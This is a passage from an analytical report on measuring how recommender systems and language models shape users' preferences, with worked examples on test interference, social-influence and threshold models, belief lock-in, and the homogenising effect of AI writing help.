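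*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that sharing data between the algorithms in a test can reverse its result. A greedy algorithm running alone can settle on the wrong item and keep losing clicks at a steady rate. When it shares data with an exploring algorithm, its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit, so it looks better than its rival. The test ranks the two correctly when the worse algorithm explores too much, but reverses them when it explores too little.

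Brennan and colleagues also found signs of this interference on a large commercial recommender. The platform had boosted recently published content in some countries and left the algorithm unchanged in others. Users in the other countries also began to engage more with recent content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the boosted countries. Randomising by country is one of several designs meant to reduce contamination, and Li and colleagues note that it also limits influence between friends. It doesn't eliminate contamination, since countries with similar tastes may share a language, celebrities and news. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous evidence.

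### The sleep reminders

A brief change to a feed can have lasting effects if the system trains on how people react. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. Each user's boost ended once one of the clips appeared in their feed.

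The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. The reminders backfired, raising treated users' late-night use by 14.75% and their total time on the app by 2.18%. These averages cover everyone assigned to the treatment, though only about 18% of them received a reminder, compared with 2% of controls. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

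Luo and colleagues think the platform had shown some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender adjusted. Their evidence is that treated users' feeds shifted towards games, anime and other categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Books and current affairs made up less of the feed. Use of live streams, which the ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same.

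Some of the evidence is weaker. Treated users became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the celebrities made the whole app more appealing. Luo and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't fully rule it out. They also expected users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content to shift towards it the most. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. The effect is also surprisingly large for one boosted clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day. People who saw a reminder because of the campaign are estimated to have nearly doubled their late-night use.

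The controls were on the same platform, so their feeds may have changed as well. Treated users' reactions trained parts of the model that served everyone, and videos that became popular with them could rank higher for controls. If the campaign shifted treated users' feeds by 5 units and controls' by 1, a comparison of the groups would find a shift of only 4. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of how far the recommender adapted as lower bounds. They expect the spillover to be small, because only a tenth of users were treated and each user's feed depends mostly on their own history.

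The lower-bound argument holds only if the control users' feeds moved in the same direction as the treated users' feeds. The result from Brennan and colleagues makes that plausible on average, but the direction can differ between users, as when the listener's click raised the stranger's score and lowered the folk fan's. The experiment gives good evidence that a small intervention can change a user's own feed for weeks. It didn't measure spillover, so only a reasoned argument supports the claim that the change reached users outside the treatment group.

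### What creators make

A feed can show only what somebody has made, and creators have reasons to make what it promotes. In the model in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024), creators try to match the tastes of the users they target. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) show that ranking by engagement rewards both good work and tricks such as clickbait, and that the two tend to occur together in equilibrium.

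The platform's choices for one viewer can also change what is available to another. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that maximises advertising revenue. The platform filters out the least able creators, shows the work of middling creators only to relevant audiences, and spreads the work of the best even to people with other interests. In a 2026 version of the paper, the platform may show some viewers videos that aren't worth their attention, because that attention gives creators a reason to make better videos for others.

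Newspapers provide recent evidence of creators adapting. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major US papers from 2017 to 2024. He measured political slant by how often headlines used partisan phrases from the Congressional Record, and found that the online headlines were more slanted. After Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, online headlines moved closer to the print ones in slant, but not in emotional tone.

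Comparing two headlines for the same article removes much of the effect of the news, but other changes in newsrooms around the same time could have contributed to the shift in headlines. Shen also estimates that removing Facebook's extra weight on ideology would eliminate about 90% of the added slant. That estimate is less certain than the shift in headlines because it depends on a model of what readers want and how editors respond.

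The headlines came from the newspapers' own websites, so someone who has never had a Facebook account could read one that an editor wrote with Facebook's ranking in mind. Taking Facebook away from that person would change nothing, even though it has influenced what they read.

Creators are unlikely to respond to a change that affects only a few users. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), the researchers, who work at the games company Roblox, describe a redesign of thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise each item. Tests before launch found no clear benefit, but results improved after launch. Creators may have updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, or the recommender may have started promoting content that looked good in it. Zheng and Zhao can't separate these explanations. They define the bias of a test that reaches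 a share $\rho$ of users as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^\star$$

where $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the effect that the test measures and $\tau^\star$ is the effect of a full launch, once creators and the system have adapted. Withdrawing a system from one user is the smallest possible test. No creator would change course for it, so the user's baseline still contains everything that creators made for the system.

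Testing a change on only some users can also overstate its effect. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analyse an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in which the platform showed some people's posts more often for two weeks. The extra likes, replies and shares led some of these people to post much more, but most barely changed how much they posted. On average, each extra reaction added 8.4 seconds to a user's time on the platform, but the most responsive 1% each spent more than two extra minutes. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that boosting everyone equally would have left the posts in their original order. An effect found by boosting some creators could therefore disappear if the platform boosted them all.

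### Language models that learn from their users

The developer of a language model can train it on what many people write and how they rate its answers. The next version answers everyone who uses it, including people whose tastes and views differ greatly from those of the people who supplied the data. A recommender mostly passes influence between similar users, but a shared language model can pass it between any of its users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback between users and models could eventually lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

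In their mathematical model, $N-1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number $\mu$. People make noisy measurements and tell the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They never talk to one another. Each belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which says how confident the holder is. The precisions develop as

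$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t$$

Here $q_t$ lists everyone's overall precision at time $t$, $p_t$ lists the part that comes from their own measurements, and the matrix $W$ records who trusts whom. The AI multiplies each person's precision by $\lambda_1$ before using it, and each person multiplies the AI's by $\lambda_2$. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

People treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief already contains theirs. They therefore count their own evidence again, become more confident, and report that confidence back to the AI. Two conditions produce lock-in: the feedback loop must exist, and the parties must trust each other too much. The exact threshold is

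$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

To see why, consider one unit of one person's confidence in a group of 100 people, with both trust values at 0.2. The AI counts 0.2 of that unit and broadcasts it to all 100 people, who each count 0.04. Together they have 4 units where there was 1, and every further round trip quadruples the total. New measurements add only the same amount of precision at each step, so they carry less and less weight. The earliest measurements, with their random errors, end up determining what everyone believes. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief converges on $\mu$ at or below the threshold, and nobody's does above it.

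Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 people both trust values need only exceed 0.1. But if the AI averages people's precisions instead of adding them, then $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves, whatever the group's size. This follows from the formula, though Qiu and colleagues don't consider the case. They do note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could work against lock-in.

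Their simulations replace the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on topics taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read all 100 opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. On all four topics, opinions became less diverse and ended near one extreme of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, opinions started in two opposing camps, and after 200 rounds almost all were at about 0.9.

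Some agreement was to be expected, because everyone listened to the same authority and no new evidence arrived. The group's move to the extremes is more interesting, because averaging the opinions would have left it near the middle. That move may reflect how this particular language model summarises and revises opinions, and the simulation can't show whether people would do the same.

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of nested clusters, and focused on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest cluster containing both:

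$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

$|T|$ is the size of the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the cluster that concepts $u$ and $v$ share. $D$ is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Diversity on these subjects fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked at the dates when the site switched to a newer version of either model, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. At all three switches with enough data, the trend in the main measure turned downwards. To check whether a change in the site's users explained this, they followed the most active 1% of users. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't ($p = 0.07$). Qiu and colleagues conclude that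 the data partially support their hypothesis.

The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and couldn't rule out every other explanation. A new version of the model may change what people ask because it is better at some tasks or refuses others, so diversity could fall at an update even if the developer had never trained on anything users wrote. The analysis also measures what people write about, not what they believe, so a narrower range of subjects doesn't show that opinions have converged, let alone on something false. A stronger test would randomly assign people to two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included recent conversations.

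### If one user stops using the system

Suppose the listener gives up her feed and her assistant while everyone else keeps theirs. The mechanisms above, together with those that work through other people, imply different results for each route:

- Influence through other people survives, because the people around her still use the system.
- Influence through creators survives too, in headlines, songs and videos that she comes across elsewhere.
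- Pooled learning in the recommender no longer reaches her directly. It would if she had switched to an older algorithm that trains on the same data, as the users in Brennan and colleagues' unchanged countries did. Random recommendations would ignore the learned scores but still draw on what creators had made for the ranked feed.
- Other users' conversations no longer reach her through the assistant's answers. In Qiu and colleagues' model, that is enough to free her: she relies on her own measurements and converges on the truth while the others stay wrong. But nobody in that model talks to anyone else, and outside it she would still hear and read what the assistant's users say.

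## What does withdrawing the system from one user at a time miss?

A user who gives up the system still lives among people who use it, and whatever reaches her through them stays in her baseline. Subtracting the one-user comparison from the all-user comparison shows how much the one-user version leaves out:

$$[Y_i(1; \mathbf{1}) - Y_i(0; \mathbf{0})] - [Y_i(1; \mathbf{1}) - Y_i(0; \mathbf{1})] = Y_i(0; \mathbf{1}) - Y_i(0; \mathbf{0})$$

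The right-hand side is the system's effect on someone who doesn't have it when everyone else does. If this effect is in the same direction as the system's effect on its own users, the one-user comparison understates the system's influence. If it is in the opposite direction, the comparison overstates the influence or even shows it in the wrong direction.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares the problem to second-hand smoke. In a cramped, badly ventilated building full of smokers, one person who quits still breathes everyone else's smoke, so her health improves less than it would if they all quit. In the trials Felton discusses, people leave social media for a few weeks while their friends stay on it. Critics cite the small effects as evidence that social media can't explain much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health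 since 2012. Felton argues that these trials are a poor test of that hypothesis, because they estimate the effect of one person quitting and the hypothesis concerns mass adoption, but doesn't claim that social media did cause the decline.

Two small models show how large the gap can be. Both were made for this report by adapting standard models of social influence, and their numbers are illustrative.

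### When people follow the average

Suppose a number $x_i$ measures how much user $i$ likes metal. It depends partly on the user and partly on what everyone else likes:

$$x_i = (1-k)(p_i + b\,w_i) + k\,m$$

Here $p_i$ is the user's own starting taste, and $w_i$ is 1 if the system serves them and 0 if not. The amount the system would shift someone who ignored everyone else is $b$. The population's average taste is $m$, and $k$ is the weight people give to it. Suppose there are a million users, $b$ is 10, and $k$ is 0.8.

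Each taste depends on the average, which in turn depends on every taste. To solve for the average, take the mean of both sides over all users, writing $\bar{p}$ for the mean starting taste and $\bar{w}$ for the share of users whom the system serves:

$$m = (1-k)(\bar{p} + b\,\bar{w}) + k\,m$$

Subtracting $km$ from both sides and dividing by $1-k$ gives

$$m = \bar{p} + b\,\bar{w}$$

The weight $k$ has dropped out. In this model people pull one another together, but their influence on one another doesn't change where the average ends up. Putting the average back into the first equation gives each user's taste:

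$$x_i = (1-k)(p_i + b\,w_i) + k(\bar{p} + b\,\bar{w})$$

If the system serves everyone instead of nobody, $w_i$ and $\bar{w}$ both rise from 0 to 1. Each user's taste rises by $(1-k)b + kb$, which is 2 + 8 = 10.

Withdrawing the system from one user lowers her $w_i$ from 1 to 0 but lowers $\bar{w}$ by only one millionth. Her taste drops by $(1-k)b + kb/n$, or 2.000008. A designer who relied on this comparison would credit the system with a fifth of its real effect on her.

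The missing 8 is spread across the other users. When she loses the system, each other user's taste falls by $kb/n$, or 0.000008, which no survey could detect. Across all 999,999 of them, the losses add up to 7.999992, and her own loss of 2.000008 brings the total to exactly 10.

The 8 points she receives from others match the 8 points she passes on because everyone in this model has equal influence. In a real network, a celebrity would pass on much more than she receives. The average amounts passed on and received would still match as long as the effects are additive, since all the influence one person exerts is influence another receives.

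The change can also be followed in rounds. If the whole population gets the system at once, each user first moves by 2. That raises the average by 2, which moves each user by another 1.6, then 1.28, and so on, so each user's total change approaches 10. If only one user gets the system, the first round raises the average by only two millionths, which moves her almost no further. Bhadra and Schweinberger call this *contagion*, in which people's outcomes affect other people's outcomes. In *spillover*, by contrast, someone's treatment affects another person directly, as when a teenager forwards an advertisement to a friend. Their example of linear contagion has a solution of the same form, with one term for each round.

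A weight of 0.8 is high. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, use nearly the same model to study the ratio of the group-level effect to the individual one. In large groups this ratio approaches $1/(1-k)$, which is 5 when $k$ is 0.8, the same as the ratio of 10 to 2. For membership of social groups at Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates randomly, they estimated a ratio of 1.4 among the eight students on a floor and 2.2 among the 28 in a dormitory. Those ratios imply weights of about 0.3 and 0.55. For crime, they estimated 1.7 across counties, 2.8 across states and 8.2 for the whole country, but they say they don't necessarily believe that social influence is as strong as these figures imply. People sort themselves into places with similar people, which can bias the ratio in either direction.

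With a weight of 0.3, the one-user comparison would find 7 of the 10 points, a much less serious underestimate. None of these estimates concerns tastes that a recommender has influenced, so the right weight for a real platform is unknown.

### Adding the direct and indirect effects

The sum of 2 and 8 is an instance of a general theorem by Hu and colleagues. Suppose that an experiment decides independently, for each of $n$ people, whether they get the treatment, giving each the same chance $\theta$. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in person $j$'s outcome when person $i$ gets the treatment instead of going without, while everyone else keeps whatever the experiment assigned them. The average direct effect follows each person's treatment to their own outcome:

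$$\tau_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[ \Delta_{ii} \right]$$

The average indirect effect follows it to everyone else's outcomes:

$$\tau_{\text{indirect}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\left[ \Delta_{ij} \right]$$

This formula adds up each person's effects on all the others and then divides by the number of people. Dividing by the number of pairs instead would reduce the 8 in the linear model to 0.000008, making the indirect effect look negligible.

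The theorem states that the two effects together equal the rate at which the average outcome changes when everyone's chance of treatment rises slightly:

$$\tau_{\text{direct}} + \tau_{\text{indirect}} = \frac{d}{d\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_i Y_i \right]$$

To prove it, let $\theta_j$ be person $j$'s chance of treatment. Anyone's expected outcome equals $\theta_j$ times its expected value if $j$ is treated, plus $1-\theta_j$ times its expected value if $j$ isn't. Raising $\theta_j$ therefore changes the expected outcome at a rate equal to the difference between those two values. Nobody else's chance changes, because the experiment assigns treatments independently. We then add these rates over every $j$ and average over people. The terms in which a person's treatment affects their own outcome make up the direct effect, and the others make up the indirect effect.

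In the linear model, the expected average taste is $\bar{p} + b\theta$, so it rises at a rate of 10. The direct effect is 2.000008 and the indirect effect is 7.999992, as before.

Hu and colleagues' theorem covers small changes from the current level of treatment, but withdrawing the system from everyone is a large change. This difference doesn't matter in the linear model, where the rate of change is 10 at every level. There, someone could measure both effects while nearly everyone has the system, add them, and get the right answer for a complete withdrawal. If the rate varied with the level of treatment, that sum could be wrong.

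### Overestimates and wrong signs

Some people want to differ from the crowd. The linear model represents this with a negative $k$, which means that each user likes metal less as it becomes more popular. If $k = -0.5$ and the system pushes everybody towards metal, withdrawing it from everyone still changes each taste by 10. This combines a direct effect of 15 with an indirect effect of −5, because each user reacts against the others' enthusiasm. A user who is the only one to lose the system still reacts against the others, so the one-user comparison removes only the direct effect. It gives $(1-k)b = 15$, which overstates the system's influence by half.

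Competition for something scarce can also make the indirect effect negative. In Hu and colleagues' example, one person's housing voucher may help them buy a home that someone else would have bought.

Withdrawing the system from one user at a time can also get the direction of its effect wrong. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) describes Michael Sobel's analysis of an American experiment that offered families in poor neighbourhoods vouchers to help them move. Families who stayed may have suffered when their neighbours left, because they lost social support. Comparing families with and without vouchers subtracts this harm from the vouchers' effect on the families who received them. If the vouchers harmed both groups, but those left behind more, the comparison would make the vouchers look beneficial.

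In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found a reversal of this kind on social media. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Active users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate only their own TikTok account, and $47 for Instagram. When asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own, students were instead willing to pay an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

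TikTok is therefore worth $55 to the average user in the one-user comparison and −$24 in the all-user comparison. The $79 difference is the average user's loss from being left out while everyone else uses TikTok. When the researchers asked why people still used the platforms, fear of missing out was the most common reason.

The researchers used real payments to measure these prices, but said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of that at about 45%. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Dislike of technology companies could also have lowered the prices, but a parallel experiment with map apps found that people still valued those apps when everyone else would lose them too. The study measures what people think a product is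 worth to them, not how it changed their tastes. It supports the idea that the two comparisons can have opposite signs, but doesn't show that this happens with influence on preferences.

### When a norm needs enough followers

In the linear model, a user always has a small influence on others, but in the second model a user can have none. One hundred users decide whether to adopt a practice, such as answering work messages at night. A user adopts it if the system persuades them, or if at least 30 others have adopted it. The system serves all 100 users and persuades 50 of them.

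This is a simple case of the threshold models in Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will. Here, persuaded users have a threshold of zero and everyone else has a threshold of 30. We assume for now that nobody has adopted the practice before the system arrives.

The 50 persuaded users start answering messages at night first. The other 50 see more than enough people doing it to follow them, so all 100 end up answering messages at night.

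If the system had never served one of the persuaded users, the other 49 would still have adopted the practice at the start, and everyone else, including her, would have followed. If it had never served one of the other 50 users, nothing would have changed either. Withdrawing the system from any one user makes no difference to her or to anyone else, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. This is true for each of the 100 users, even though no one would have adopted the practice if the system had served no one.

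We can now leave out increasing numbers of persuaded users, starting each time from a population with no adopters. With 20 left out, the remaining 30 are just enough to bring in everyone else. Leaving out a 21st reduces them to 29, one too few for the other 71 users to adopt, so the total falls from 100 to 29. Each further persuaded user left out reduces the total by one.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that the outcome has more causes than it needs. If two arsonists set fire to opposite ends of a house, it would have burned down if only one of them had done it, but arson still caused the fire. Similarly, the system has persuaded 20 more people than the practice needed, so withdrawing it from any one user doesn't change the outcome. Withdrawing it from 21 users would, but the 21st isn't special, because any of the 50 could have been the 21st.

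Better measurement can't solve this problem. In the linear model, a designer with perfect instruments could measure a million tiny effects and add them up, but in the threshold model the effects of withdrawing the system from one user at a time are all exactly zero, so their sum is zero too.

Hu and colleagues' theorem still holds. When nearly everyone has the system, slightly changing everyone's chance of being served makes almost no difference to adoption, so it is correct that the direct and indirect effects are both zero and sum to zero. The effect appears at lower levels of coverage. If each user has a 60% chance of being served, the system persuades 30 people on average. The direct effect is then about 0.25, meaning that serving a user raises their probability of adopting by 25 percentage points on average. The indirect effect is about 4, meaning that serving one more user adds about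 four adopters among other people.

Integrating the two effects over every chance from 0 to 1 gives the system's whole effect of 100 adoptions, 30 from the direct effect and 70 from the indirect effect. Serving people one at a time gives the same split, because each of the first 30 persuaded users adds their own adoption and the 30th also brings in the remaining 70 people.

Real people's thresholds vary, which would usually make the collapse less sudden. The model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else. But whatever the exact thresholds are, a one-user comparison will tend to miss the system's role when a norm has many more followers than are needed to sustain it.

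### Which direct effect?

In the threshold model, the direct effect is zero when everyone else has the system and about 0.25 when each user has a 60% chance of it. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, show when such differences arise. They summarise the treatment of everyone who can affect person $i$ as an *exposure* $e$, with $e = 0$ if none of them is treated. Any potential outcome can then be written as

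$$Y_i(w, e) = \alpha_i + \beta_i w + B_i(e) + w\,C_i(e)$$

where $w$ is the person's own treatment. The term $\beta_i$ is the effect of that treatment when nobody else has it. $B_i(e)$ is the effect of other people's treatment on someone without it, and $C_i(e)$ records how the two interact. The direct effect at exposure $e$ is therefore

$$\beta_i + C_i(e)$$

This is the same at every exposure only if $C_i$ is zero, meaning that the effects of a person's own treatment and other people's treatment add up. They do in the linear model but not in the threshold model, where the system's persuasion is redundant once the norm holds.

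The table gives the average outcome in each of four cases. Linear outcomes are changes in taste relative to a world without the system, rounded to whole numbers. Threshold outcomes are the probability that a user adopts the practice, averaged over all 100 users.

| | Linear, nobody else served | Linear, everyone else served | Threshold, nobody else served | Threshold, everyone else served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
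| User not served | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| User served | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the linear model, serving the user adds 2 in either column. In the threshold model, it adds 0.5 if nobody else has the system and nothing if everyone else does. The total effect in the threshold model is 1 regardless of order, but the direct effect accounts for half of it if the system reaches the user first and none of it if the system reaches everyone else first.

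Karwa and colleagues use separate names for these quantities. *Average* effects compare fixed situations, such as a person having or not having the treatment when nobody else has it. *Expected* effects average over the situations that a particular treatment assignment policy would produce. The expected direct effect, which Hu and colleagues call the average direct effect, depends on the policy unless the effects are additive. Two studies of the same recommender could therefore report different values for "the direct effect" and both be correct.

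Vaccines show how large the disagreement can be. VanderWeele and colleagues discuss an illustrative cholera trial, based on real data, in which researchers vaccinate either 30% or 50% of each group. At 30% coverage, vaccination directly prevents 3.64 cases per 1,000 people a year. At 50%, it directly prevents only 1.30, because the programme already protects unvaccinated people through their vaccinated neighbours. Raising coverage from 30% to 50% prevents 2.81 cases per 1,000 among the unvaccinated. Being vaccinated at 50% coverage rather than unvaccinated at 30% therefore prevents 4.11 cases per 1,000, the sum of 2.81 and 1.30.

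The same issue affects tests on platforms. A trial that gives a new recommender to 1% of users estimates its direct effect when almost nobody else has it, whereas a holdout test, which removes an established recommender from 1% of users, estimates that effect when almost everybody else has it. If the recommender helps to sustain a norm, the trial could show a substantial effect and the holdout almost none. Hu and colleagues give examples of models in which the direct and indirect effects vary with coverage and may even change sign. They warn that data from a population with 30% immunisation probably can't show what would happen at 50% without further assumptions about how infections spread.

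### After the system is gone

So far, "without the system" has meant that the system never existed for the users in question, which is different from switching it off. Suppose all 100 users in the threshold model already answer messages at night when the company shuts the system down. The system no longer persuades anyone, but each user still sees 99 others answering at night, far more than the 30 needed, so they all continue.

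Threshold models often have more than one stable outcome. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits this finding to Thomas Schelling, and notes that Granovetter looked for the outcome a population would reach starting from zero adopters. Without the system, a population that starts with no adopters stays at zero, and one that starts with 100 stays at 100. If 71 people gave up the practice together, the remaining 29 would be too few to bring anyone back and would soon give up as well. Unless about that many people quit together, the norm continues after the system that created it is withdrawn.

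The all-user comparison can therefore fail too, if the baseline starts too late. Suppose a designer simulates random recommendations for the whole population, starting today. The simulation begins and ends with 100 adopters of the norm, so the system appears to have had no influence. The policy baseline in Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives also starts from the present. Carroll and colleagues start from the user's first day, which avoids the problem in principle. But the simulation would have to take the whole population back together, because a user taken back alone would return to a world where everyone else already followed the norm.

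Tastes in the linear model return to their natural level once the system shuts down, because the model has only one stable outcome, but social influence slows the return. Suppose people respond each week to the previous week's average, and the average is 10 points above its natural level when the system shuts down. It is 8 points above after one week, 6.4 after two, and still more than 1 point above after ten. A study that switched the system off for everyone for two weeks would measure a drop of 3.6 points, about a third of the system's true effect.

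People can also stay changed after the system stops affecting them. Felton distinguishes the effect of joining social media from the effect of quitting it. A teenager who develops a habit of comparing herself with others online may not lose it in three weeks offline. To test whether social media harmed 16-year-olds, Felton would compare those who started using it at 14 with those who never used it. Typical trials instead take people who have used it for years and compare those who quit for a few weeks with those who continue. The two designs need different participants, because Felton's must start with teenagers who have never used social media.

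*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of asymmetry in a field experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved chronological-feed users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of political attitudes. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it.

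This is probably because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Among people who started on the algorithm, the share was about 10% whether they switched or not.

A small sample doesn't explain the missing effect of switching the algorithm off, since about three times as many participants started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. But people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Other users' continued access to the algorithm doesn't easily explain the asymmetry either. If tastes depended only on current feeds and social influence worked as in the linear model, switching the algorithm on or off for one person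 would have equal and opposite effects. The study didn't switch the algorithm off for everyone, so it can't show whether attitudes across the platform would have shifted back.

Some effects of an AI system may last after it is withdrawn, while others fade. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without. Students performed better with ChatGPT, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access. Using ChatGPT also made their ideas more alike, and this similarity remained at a follow-up 30 days after the experiment. The sample was small, and the study measured creative work rather than preferences. If the result holds more widely, a designer who switched off an assistant and checked only how well people performed would miss the lasting similarity in their ideas.

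A system's influence can also outlast it by passing to people who never used it. In Brinkmann and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the machines' strategy passed to later generations that had no machines, so withdrawing the machines from those generations would have changed nothing.

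## Can shifts too small to matter for one user matter for a population?

So far, individual comparisons have failed because users influence one another. But even if they didn't, and the one-user and all-user comparisons agreed, a designer who knew the system's exact effect on every user could still miss a harm. The diversity of a population's views and the result of an election depend on everyone's preferences together, and shifts that hardly matter to any one person can change either a great deal.

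### Variety and close votes

Two calculations made for this report show how. In the first, a million people hold views on some question, and their views follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average $\mu$. An assistant moves each person 30% of the way towards the average view:

$$x_i' = x_i + 0.3\,(\mu - x_i)$$

The developer fixed $\mu$ using text that people wrote before the assistant existed, so no user affects another. In a normal distribution, people are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the middle. The average shift is therefore 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.24 standard deviations, which social scientists would usually call small.

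Everyone is now 0.7 times as far from the average as before. Variance is the average squared distance, so it falls by 51% (0.7² = 0.49). Unusual views decline most, with the number of people more than two of the original standard deviations from the average falling from about 45,500 to about 4,300. The average view hasn't moved, so a designer who tracked only the average would find no effect.

Shifts of the same average size could instead increase variance. If the assistant moved each person by 0.24 standard deviations but tossed a coin to decide the direction, variance would rise by about 6%. The result therefore also depends on how each person's shift relates to where everyone else started, which one user's record can't show.

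The second example is an election with a million voters, split 49.8% to 50.2%, so the trailing side is 4,000 votes behind. A system raises each voter's chance of choosing that side by 0.3 percentage points. On average, this moves 3,000 votes from the leading side to the trailing side, which then wins by 2,000. If voters decide independently, chance will rarely change either side's total by more than 1,000 votes, so the system has raised the trailing side's probability of winning from almost zero to at least 97%.

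About 997 voters in every 1,000 vote as they would have anyway. A standard randomised trial would need two groups of about 436,000 voters each, together most of the electorate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Knowing how people voted last time would reduce that number. In an election split 45% to 55%, the same influence would not change the result, so whether it does harm depends on how the other voters are divided.

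The election result affects everyone, including people who never used the system. So the no-interference assumption can hold for people's preferences but not for what happens to them as a result. A penalty on changes in preferences doesn't account for those outcomes.

### Do language models make people's work more alike?

The first example assumes a pull towards the average. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that language models exert a similar pull on people's writing, perspectives and reasoning. A model learns to predict the next word, which favours common phrasings and ideas over rare ones. Later training on human ratings can reduce variety further. Millions of people then get suggestions from the same few models.

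According to the review, the pull is towards the norms of English-speaking and better-off populations rather than a neutral middle. The review describes an experiment in which Indian participants used AI suggestions while writing about subjects such as food. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost references to local rituals and symbols. In the formula above, replacing $\mu$ with another fixed point also moves the average, but variance still falls by 51%.

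Much of the review's evidence concerns text that models wrote or helped to write. In an early and influential experiment of this kind, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), people wrote short stories online, some with story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more similar to one another, so assessing writers one at a time would have shown mostly improvements and missed the loss of variety. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from the help while the range of new stories narrows.

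A preregistered experiment from July 2026 suggests that the effect depends on what people use the AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, and others received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation. A third group had to think of their own metaphor first and received AI help only with the explanation. The researchers represented each metaphor as a vector and measured how close it was to the average of the others on the same topic. Higher numbers in the table mean that the metaphors were more alike.

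| Average similarity of metaphors | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI helps only with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native English speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

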